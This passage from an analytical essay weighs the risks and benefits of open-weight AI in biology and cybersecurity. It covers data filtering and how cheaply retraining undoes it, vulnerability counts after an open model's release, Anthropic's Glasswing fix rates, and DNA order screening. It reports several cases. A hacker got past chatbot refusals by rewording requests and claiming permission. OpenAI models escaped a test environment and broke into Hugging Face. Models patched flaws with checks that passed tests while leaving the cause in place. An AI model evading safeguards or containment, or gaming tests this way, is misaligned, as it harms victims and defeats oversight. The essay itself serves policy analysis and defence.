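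O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models fairly harmless questions from a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, reading and common sense.

The more important test for open release was whether someone could restore the missing knowledge. The team trained the filtered models further on biological text related to the threat questions, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtering remained substantially effective throughout. Safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps, so filtering was more than ten times as durable. It also withstood further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which undid the best of those safeguards. This matters because companies routinely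 adapt open models to their own work and could accidentally remove a less durable safeguard.

The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, stopped them from using such passages. But none of the defenses worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

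O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the text with a search engine can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive when the answer is a single fact, but less so when the user needs help understanding a paper or working out why an experiment failed, which is the kind of help novices lack. Current models also routinely search the web, so attacks of this kind take no special skill.

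The team also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the threat questions.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that attacking a Deep Ignorance model with 10,000 steps of training would cost about $50 in computing, and that someone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. That is about a tenth of the price of one of Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox.

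Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle. Building the public test and its matching collection of about 24,000 documents cost more than $200,000, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get expert help. Nobody has measured how good the text has to be. An attacker might also be able to generate some of it with an older open model trained on unfiltered data.

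For some specialized models, the data removed by filtering are easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As the models scaled up, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins.

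Then they retrained the filtered models on the missing sequences. Even for the largest model, full recovery cost at most about $80. Viral sequences are available in public databases, so in this case an attacker doesn't need to build a collection of documents. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* similarly found that retraining could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that models may pick up relevant signals from the remaining data.

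Recovery did take more resources in larger models, which is encouraging for even larger systems. Maiwald and colleagues also cite two groups that found filtering more effective in larger language models, up to 5 billion parameters. But the leading open models are hundreds of times larger, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on one. These models may also be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, which a model of 6.9 billion parameters could not.

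Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made recovery harder by filtering the training data and also interrupting training at intervals to push the model away from the unwanted subject. They used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much retraining text to match an unfiltered model as they would have needed after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the Deep Ignorance models, an attack that costs $100 would cost about $2,000. A determined group could still afford that, but it would have to train on about 6 billion tokens, and finding enough good text might be harder than paying for the computing.

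These obstacles would deter many amateurs if each had to overcome them alone. But one skilled person can restore the missing knowledge and post the retrained model for everyone else. The protection therefore depends less on what a typical amateur can do than on whether anyone with the skill and data is willing to share such a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful retraining as an unsolved problem.

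### Narrow knowledge and general skill

Filtering works better for some kinds of content than for others. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, and whose models sometimes became easier to manipulate. They argue that a model can pick up general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, from many sources. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows.

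They did not test filtering in cybersecurity, but their reasoning suggests that it would work less well there. Fixing a memory error and exploiting it both require understanding how it arises. Much of what GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, such as diagnosing crashes, was ordinary debugging. Even if a developer deleted every published exploit from the training data, a model that learned to program well could still build new ones. Deleting enough code to prevent this would ruin the model for defenders.

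Some dangerous biological skill is also general, which makes the contrast less sharp. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to biological risk, not the ability to carry out an attack. A filter that removes only openly hazardous documents could therefore leave much of the troubleshooting skill that worries biosecurity experts. A broader filter would remove more of that skill, along with material that medical researchers use. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in high-school and college biology, but they excluded virology and medical genetics from that check because they overlap heavily with the threat questions. The harm to legitimate virologists is therefore unknown.

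Defenders in biology could probably manage without the knowledge that filtering removes from open models, since a company can give many of them an unfiltered closed model. Defenders such as vaccine laboratories can also supply their own papers to a filtered open model, because filtering does not prevent a model from using information in its prompt. Attackers can do the same, which makes filtering less effective against them.

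Even an imperfect filter could change the decision about a general model. In the earlier break-even example, a model that combined cyber skill under fast patching with biological skill under weak screening broke even where 1 + 1.59c = 4.37c², at a level of about 0.69, while a model with cyber skill alone broke even at 2.0. Biology contributes 3.39 of the 4.37 on the harm side. If filtering halved the biological harm and changed nothing else, the 4.37 would fall to 2.68 and the combined break-even level would rise to about 0.98. If it removed 90 percent of the biological harm, the 4.37 would fall to 1.33 and the level would rise to about 1.65. These figures depend on all the assumptions of that example, and no experiment has shown what share of the harm a filter would prevent in a model as capable as GLM-5.3.

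Filtering biology data out of a new model's training set does little if people can already download an unfiltered model with equal biological ability. It helps most when the model would otherwise be more capable in biology than any released so far, and the benefit lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable unfiltered model.

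## Cyber attack and patching observed since capable open weights appeared

Tests cannot show how often criminals use an open model or how many flaws defenders repair with one. For software, some evidence from ordinary use has built up since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that only trusted partners had the model at first. By early September, anyone could download it. GLM-5.3 builds exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April. Its release is therefore a rough natural experiment. If open weights at that level cause a surge of successful attacks, the surge should have started in the autumn.

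There is no control group for measuring the effect of GLM-5.3's release. Closed models improved in the same months, and companies used them to search for flaws on a very large scale. Attackers could already download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 added less to what they had than it would have if there had been no earlier open-weight models. Victims may not notice a break-in for months, and few can tell whether the intruder used a model, or which one.

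### Twice as many known vulnerabilities

Each publicly reported vulnerability normally gets an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The tracker CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

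The pace of new CVEs rose sharply after the summer. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, lists 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months of the year, or about 7,200 a month. To reach CVE.ICU's total by mid-November, the rate must have averaged above 16,000 a month from September on. This is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 was responsible, although the timing fits its release. Researchers usually give maintainers weeks or months to fix a flaw before publishing it, so they probably found many of September's flaws before the weights were out. Zero Day Clock also notes that more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the count even if nobody finds more flaws.

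According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of these vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed stable. If the total number of vulnerabilities has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too, from roughly 670 in 2025 to 1,400 in 2026.

The second number is hard to reconcile with Zero Day Clock, which reports that catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities added 674 entries in the first eight months. At that pace they would have added about 880 by mid-November. Either exploitation accelerated sharply in the autumn, or the true share for 2026 is below 1.4 percent, perhaps because many of the flaws are too new for anyone to have noticed an attack. Zero Day Clock does not divide the count of exploited vulnerabilities by the count of published ones, partly because the change in who can issue CVE numbers affects only the published count.

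The catalogues also miss attacks. In November, more than 100 CVEs appeared for OpenEMR, a free health-records program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. None of the flaws appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The report doesn't link the attacks to AI, and attacks on decoys don't show how many clinics lost data.

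Exploitation this fast is now common. In the security firm Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026, 71% of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026).

### Black October

So many serious flaws became public in the second half of October that people online began to call the month "Black October." *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) describes eight cases from about one week, including flaws in the code-hosting service GitLab and some Linux vulnerabilities that someone posted in the wrong group chat.

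The most disruptive case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP that could let an attacker run code on a server. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) estimates that nearly 70 percent of websites use PHP. Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found the flaws independently using two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Calif was working in an OpenAI program to protect open-source software, and Wiz belongs to Google Cloud.

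The PHP Group had planned to publish the fix on October 22 but released it a day early because news of the flaws had leaked. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the working exploit, and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours before the agreed time. Attackers were already using the flaws by the time the patch was out. Part of the disruption came from operators, many of whom shut down their own servers as a precaution. Some critics thought the danger was exaggerated, because AI-written exploits can depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as a server that already runs code an attacker has uploaded.

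PHP2Shell is poor evidence for or against open weights because defenders used closed models to find the flaws, people leaked them, and it is unclear which models the attackers used.

An audit in 2024 had already found one of the two flaws, but the PHP Foundation set it aside because it had bigger concerns, its developers could not agree on a fix, and nobody could see how to exploit it. Old bug trackers contain many flaws that maintainers dismissed because they saw no way to exploit them. A downloadable model that can turn a vague description into an exploit gives both attackers and defenders a reason to re-examine all of them. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, who thinks that agents working from public clues have weakened the practice of keeping a flaw secret until its fix is ready.

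### Which models attackers used

The best-documented criminal case of 2026 involved closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The research group OALABS obtained his working files from a server he had compromised. He was not very skilled, and had edited his résumé on that server, revealing his name and that he lived in Addis Ababa. He often gave the models only vague instructions, and they researched the targets, wrote the exploit code and collected the data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request, stressed that he had permission, and got what he wanted.

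Uren argues that the same man could now do as well with the open-weight model Qwen 3.6. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about what the model could do, not a record of an attack. Even if he is right, an open model added little risk for this kind of crime, because closed models had already given a weak attacker most of what he needed.

It is unclear how much criminals have used GLM-5.3. OALABS could name the models in the Addis Ababa case only because the hacker was careless with his files. Developers of closed models can find misuse in their logs and publish it, but Z.ai gets no such logs when someone runs GLM-5.3 on rented chips. Known cases will therefore involve closed models more often even if attackers use open and closed models equally, so a lack of public attributions to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that attacks with it are rare.

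### Glasswing's fix rate

The largest defensive effort also used closed models. Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7. According to Fasano and colleagues, it let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. VulnCheck, a persistent critic of the project, points out in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 were with maintainers and not marked fixed.

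The ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic's own scans found in open-source projects, so its 217 fixes do not show how many of the 10,000 flaws defenders have fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without reporting to the ledger. There is some evidence that partners have been fixing many flaws. In an early update on the project, Anthropic said that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

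Even for open-source software, 217 is too low. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws that maintainers had patched by November 2. The ledger reveals the details of a flaw only when its disclosure window closes, which probably explains most of the difference. The counts over time are more informative than either total:

| 2026 | Candidate flaws | Reported to maintainers | Patched, by Anthropic's count | Marked fixed in the ledger |
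|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | no figure |
| September 8 | 26,153 | about 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of the dashboard's text preserved by the Openwall mailing list (2026), and the September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). VulnCheck concludes from the last column that fixes have stalled, with only 15 more in two months. But Anthropic counts 208 fixes released by maintainers in that time, about the same pace as before.

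Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also treats the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but the definition doesn't support that reading. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence of rediscovery.

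The larger criticism still holds. Each month between May and November, maintainers received about 650 new reports and patched about 100 flaws. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the reports already waiting, even if no new ones arrived.

In the extended zero-day model, more searching by both sides never leaves attackers with fewer usable flaws if at least half of the flaws defenders find stay open. In November, 88 percent of the reported flaws were unpatched, and the share would be about 75 percent even if half of all the reports were mistaken. The unpatched share should fall as maintainers catch up, and attackers don't see the unpublished reports. But in these projects and months, finding flaws faster had not yet given defenders the advantage the model allows for.

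### Validating, shipping and installing

The first delay is checking that a reported flaw is real. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2 percent of those reviewed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human validation as the company's bottleneck. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, and nearly 5,000 unchecked reports have gone to projects that requested them.

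Maintainers rate the findings lower than the reviewers do. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, had received 45 of Anthropic's reports by November 6 and worked through 34 of them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were undecided. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Inflated ratings waste maintainers' time because they have to read the reports rated most severe first. Since October 26, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, where attackers can also read them.

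Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. Cornelißen's AI-assisted search cross-checks every finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 reports, compared with about 12 percent of Anthropic's. Cornelißen is describing his own work, and his search covers 15 projects to Anthropic's 680, which makes follow-up easier. But the comparison suggests that the bottleneck is skilled attention, which a free model only partly supplies.

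AI is less reliable at patching flaws than its skill at finding them would suggest. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six hard cases are a small sample, and they probably make the models look worse than they would on routine bugs. But the result weakens an earlier argument for openness, that a model which reveals a flaw can also write the patch, because an attacker can still use any route that an incomplete patch leaves open.

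Large vendors get through these steps much faster than volunteers do. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities on October 13, more than in any full year before 2026. The previous record, set a month earlier, was nearly 1,000, about ten times the usual number. Microsoft attributes the number of discoveries to language models. Attackers were known to have exploited only one of the October flaws before the fix.

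Every customer then has to install the update, and security specialists warned that such large updates strain corporate teams. A company with a test laboratory can check an update against its own programs in days, but a small clinic may have nobody to do it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that Moody's had found exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Combined with Rapid7's figure, this means attacks often begin about twelve weeks before a typical victim has patched the vulnerability.

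*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls the slowest of these victims trailing-edge organizations. They run old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. This may have been a reasonable risk while attacks took skilled labor, because few criminals would spend weeks on a small firm with little to steal. AI makes attacks cheap enough that minor targets are worth attacking. It also shortens the time between a fix and an exploit, so catching up with today's well-run companies would no longer be enough.

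Lohn's hope that defenders may be able to find and fix most flaws looks realistic for Microsoft and browser makers. For the clinics that run OpenEMR, the main problem has been slow patching rather than finding flaws. In the earlier example, slow patching nearly halved the break-even level, and the levels with fast and slow patching may each be right for different organizations in the same country. If a release threshold were based on the best defenders, most of the harm would fall on the others.

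### Open models in defense

The clearest example of an open model helping a defender comes from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help contain the attack. The attacking models were closed, whereas the usual worry is that attackers will use open ones.

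Incident responders may want an open-weight model because it can keep stolen passwords and customer data on the company's own machines and because it rarely refuses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in cyber tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers could not finish. Developers of closed models run programs that relax these restrictions for vetted security workers, but a company that has not joined one before an attack may have no time to apply.

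Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot change that quickly. Both could be right, since Delangue is describing a company full of AI engineers and Papadatos is describing an organization that is slow to adopt new technology. Hugging Face also has an interest in the argument, as its business depends on people sharing open models. One incident is not enough to tell whether Hugging Face would have done worse with a closed model under a vetted program.

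Z.ai has also offered GLM-5.3 for defense. Alongside the model it released OpenVuln, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai's own searches with GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. This is about nine flaws per project, slightly more than Anthropic has reported. But it counts discoveries, which turned out to be the least informative figure at Glasswing. The number of flaws that maintainers confirmed and repaired would be much better evidence of whether open weights help defenders.

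### Whether an open Mythos would have been "fine"

In early October, before the PHP disclosures, Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter *Interconnects AI* that the warnings about Mythos had been wrong. He thought GLM-5.3, whose weights had been out for more than a month, was as capable as Mythos, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open model in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump.

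Black October brought Lambert a good deal of criticism, and he replied on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stands by the claim but says he is nervous about it. He concedes that he should have defined "fine," that the word may not suit an expensive overhaul of how the industry makes software, and that some people in AI safety had described the risk reasonably. He also quotes the warnings he had in mind, from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster," and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who predicted "chaos." Lambert thinks the chaos has so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products.

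Microsoft's October update gives his argument some support. About six weeks after GLM-5.3 became available to download, Microsoft's software still had more than 1,400 open flaws, and attackers were known to have exploited only one of them. Of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers have exploited two. Lambert also points out that a working exploit, such as Epoch AI's for Firefox, is only one step in an attack.

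The main weakness is that he uses conditions in August to judge what an open release would have done in April. By August, Glasswing's partners had been searching their own products with Mythos for four months, and open-source maintainers had patched about 400 of the flaws it and other Claude models had found. Had Mythos been released openly in April, attackers could have used it on software without any of those repairs, and security teams would not yet have prepared for it. If the autumn was calm because defenders had a head start, that supports withholding a model for a while, but is little evidence of what would have happened without the delay.

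A month was also too short a test. Criminals need time to build tools around a new model, and victims need time to notice attacks. The Microsoft figure has the same problem, because it counts only detected exploitation. It also concerns software with private source code, on which open models have been tested less. Harm to trailing-edge organizations also gets little news coverage, so a hundred small clinics could lose their records without anyone calling it a disaster for the internet.

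On the evidence so far, Lambert seems right that open weights at this level did not cripple cyber infrastructure within about two months. That rules out the most dramatic forecasts for an August release, but it does not show that an April release would have gone as well, or that attacks on poorly defended organizations have not risen.

Better data could settle much of this, and the most useful would be a monthly count of organizations that attackers broke into, dated by when each intrusion began. A CVE count gives the same weight to a flaw that hit one company and a flaw that hit ten thousand. Lambert's view implies that the number of organizations broken into would rise steadily through 2026, while the warnings imply that it would jump once the weights were released.

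Comparing attacks on different software would help to separate the effects of open and closed models. In tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded against Firefox and failed against Chrome. If it is behind new attacks, attacks should have risen more on the kinds of software it can exploit than on the kinds it can't. Incident responders could also record which model an intruder used whenever they recover the intruder's tools, as OALABS did, and closed developers could publish how many accounts they ban for hacking each month. If bans fell while attacks kept rising, that would suggest that criminals had moved to open models.

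Anthropic already holds much of the evidence on the April question. Its ledger contains dated, sealed records of open-source flaws its models found, and its partners have similar lists for their own products. Researchers could check which of the dangerous flaws were still unpatched at the start of September, and whether GLM-5.3 can find and exploit them. If most were still unpatched and attackers did not exploit them all autumn, Lambert is probably right about April as well. If defenders had already patched most of them, the head start may explain why so little happened.

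## How fast biological defenses have been built

Open-source maintainers took about seven months to patch 629 of the flaws that Anthropic's models found, and critics called that slow. The fastest vaccine programs in history, against COVID-19, took nearly eleven months to get from the virus's genome to the first authorization based on a large trial. Amodei argued in July that defense against a pandemic-level virus would take years even in the best case. The COVID-19 record supports this for the world as a whole, but less clearly for rich countries. Some other biological defenses don't require knowing the pathogen in advance, but they have their own delays.

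### From genome to vaccination

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. Moderna's vaccine then took 342 days to reach US authorization:

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | January 11 to January 13 | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses for people | January 13 to March 16 | 63 |
| Early trials | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
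| Large trial and US review | July 27 to December 18 | 144 |

Designing Moderna's vaccine took less than 1 percent of the time needed to get it authorized. If an AI model had produced the same design instantly and nothing else had changed, the authorization would have come on December 16 instead of December 18. The large trial was slow because participants had to catch the virus before researchers could compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people, and its final analysis rested on 196 cases. A model might help choose trial sites where infections are about to rise, but the trial would still have to wait for participants to fall ill.

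The two days are somewhat misleading, because researchers had spent years on related coronaviruses and already knew which viral protein to use and how to stabilize it. For a less familiar pathogen, design could be the longest stage, as it has been for HIV, and a better AI model would save far more time. Whether the model was open or closed would hardly matter, since a company could give the few vaccine developers access to a closed one.

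Delivering the vaccines took longer than developing them. The United States had fully vaccinated half its population by early August 2021, about 19 months after the genome appeared. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the US think tank Institute for Progress. So "years" is right for most of the world and slightly too long for the richest countries, at least for a virus researchers were unusually well prepared for.

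This timeline also limits what defenders can do with a defender-first window. Software defenders can start looking for flaws the day they receive a model because the software already exists, but nobody can start on a vaccine for a pathogen that an attacker hasn't made yet. Defenders could use the window to prepare prototype vaccines for families of viruses, which would help if the eventual threat resembled viruses in one of those families.

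### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission, an international effort begun in 2021, aims for this kind of preparation, so that tests, treatments and vaccines are available within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. Moderna took 342 days, 242 more than the target allows. The *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) from IPPS, the temporary secretariat that tracks progress, concluded in January that the target is not yet achievable in many areas.

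Much of the difficulty is a lack of money. Spending on research into these products fell again in the 2024 fiscal year, and several major donors made deep cuts in 2025. The US government closed a group of research centers looking for antiviral drugs and Project NextGen, which funded improved COVID-19 vaccines. Treatments have suffered most. IPPS found that drug candidates are concentrated in early development and that few advance to mid-stage trials. It also found that the arrangements for activating a rapid response have not been tested enough.

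Nine African countries now have medicines regulators that meet the World Health Organization's standard for a stable, well-functioning system, and vaccine manufacturing on the continent is expanding. IPPS also expects AI to shorten development considerably. This is plausible for antiviral drugs, since finding a good candidate is much harder than copying a known protein into an existing type of vaccine. But if early-stage candidates already wait for money and trials, a model that produces more of them will mostly add to the number waiting. Glasswing had the same problem when its reports arrived faster than maintainers could handle them.

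### Screening DNA orders

Because vaccines arrive late, it is important to stop an attacker earlier. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published sequence usually needs synthetic DNA. Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer before shipping. Writing for IFP, staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio report that they assessed more than 200 other points where defenders might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as screening.

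In January, Amodei noted that no US federal rule required screening. The White House issued one on November 5. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of a genetic sequence, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm their customers' identities, report any order the software flags, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. A researcher who breaks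 the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. NTI wants Congress to extend it to the whole market, and bills to require screening are pending in both chambers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further objections from biosecurity researchers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that the requirement doesn't cover fragments shorter than 50 letters. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that people can also modify organisms without ordering a synthetic genome. NIST has much to do in little time, without assured funding. If open models in biology trail closed ones by roughly the four to seven months that AISI measured in cyber, developers will publish at least one more generation before the policy is fully in force.

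European governments are further behind. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The UK has published guidance for users and providers. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering legislation, and that one option was to amend existing laws to make suppliers verify that their customers are legitimate.

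Nobody knows exactly how many suppliers screen today. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. About 70 percent are in China, the United States and the EU, so rules from a few governments could cover most of them.

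IFP argues that even if an attacker needs only one careless supplier, they often won't know which one it is, and a wrong guess may lead to a visit from the police. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did.

A simple calculation, separate from IFP's own model, illustrates how much depends on follow-up. Let b be the chance that a supplier chosen at random blocks a dangerous order, which is the share of suppliers that screen multiplied by how often their screening works. Let r be the chance that a blocked order ends the attempt, through arrest or discouragement. If the attacker otherwise tries again, the chance of eventually getting the DNA is

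(1 − b) / (1 − b + b · r)

Suppose screening works 90 percent of the time, half of blocked orders end the attempt, and the attacker tries again after the rest. The attacker then succeeds 90 percent of the time if 20 percent of suppliers screen, 63 percent if 60 percent screen, and 44 percent at IFP's target of 80 percent. If nobody follows up blocked orders and attackers never give up, they always succeed eventually. The new American duty to report flagged orders may therefore matter as much as the duty to block them.

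In the earlier break-even example, strong screening cut the harm from amateurs by 80 percent and raised biology's break-even level from 0.56 to 1.06. Even if every amateur had to order DNA, meeting IFP's target would cut that harm only to 44 percent of its original level, which would raise the break-even level to about 0.80. On these numbers, the strong-screening case assumes more than IFP's target would deliver, though the calculation omits people whom screening deters from ordering.

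Keeping attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen orders is security through obscurity. It is reasonable by Swire's test because each attempt to buy a dangerous sequence costs money and risks exposure. IFP warns that public lists of suppliers that screen would weaken this protection. The US policy partly conflicts with this secrecy because grantees have to know which suppliers are certified. A law requiring every supplier to screen would largely remove the conflict.

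Cost is a weak reason to delay screening DNA orders. Free software can check sequences, and the larger expense is checking customers. In a study cited by IFP, checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so the AI-assisted check would add less than 2 percent even for a customer who orders once. One analysis estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, though such estimates depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of an engineered pandemic.

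### A patch for screening software

Biology's nearest counterpart to a software patch was a fix for a flaw in screening software. In *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, reported that AI protein-design tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognize their sequences. They tested more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins on a computer and made none of the harmful ones. They told the software's vendors before publishing, as security researchers do with a serious vulnerability, and several vendors updated their products.

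The updated tools flagged, on average, about 97 percent of the versions that the team judged most likely to still work. It is unclear how dangerous the missed versions would be. According to IFP, when researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. An attacker would have the same trouble and no easy way to tell which designs worked.

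The fix was like a software patch in speed, since a handful of vendors could write it and send it to their customers without trials or factories. But it improves only the screening of orders and leaves people as susceptible as before. It also does nothing at suppliers that don't screen. If half of all suppliers used a tool that caught 97 percent of dangerous orders, an attacker choosing a supplier at random would still succeed on the first attempt slightly more than half the time. IFP ranked AI-assisted evasion below gaps in screening coverage in June because an attacker has little reason to disguise an order if many suppliers never check it.

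That ranking may not hold for long. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (November 6, 2026), Monrad and colleagues write that AI agents may have made many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches, and that screening gene-length orders alone is no longer enough. They are working on screening shorter fragments and on algorithms that are harder to evade. They also concede that synthesis screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. This admission deserves some weight because Sentinel Bio has championed screening for years.

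NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function, so that a DNA supplier could identify where a design came from. This would be most useful with hosted models, because people who run a design tool on their own computers can usually change its code to turn off watermarking, or could choose a tool that doesn't add a watermark.

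### Detection, masks and clean air

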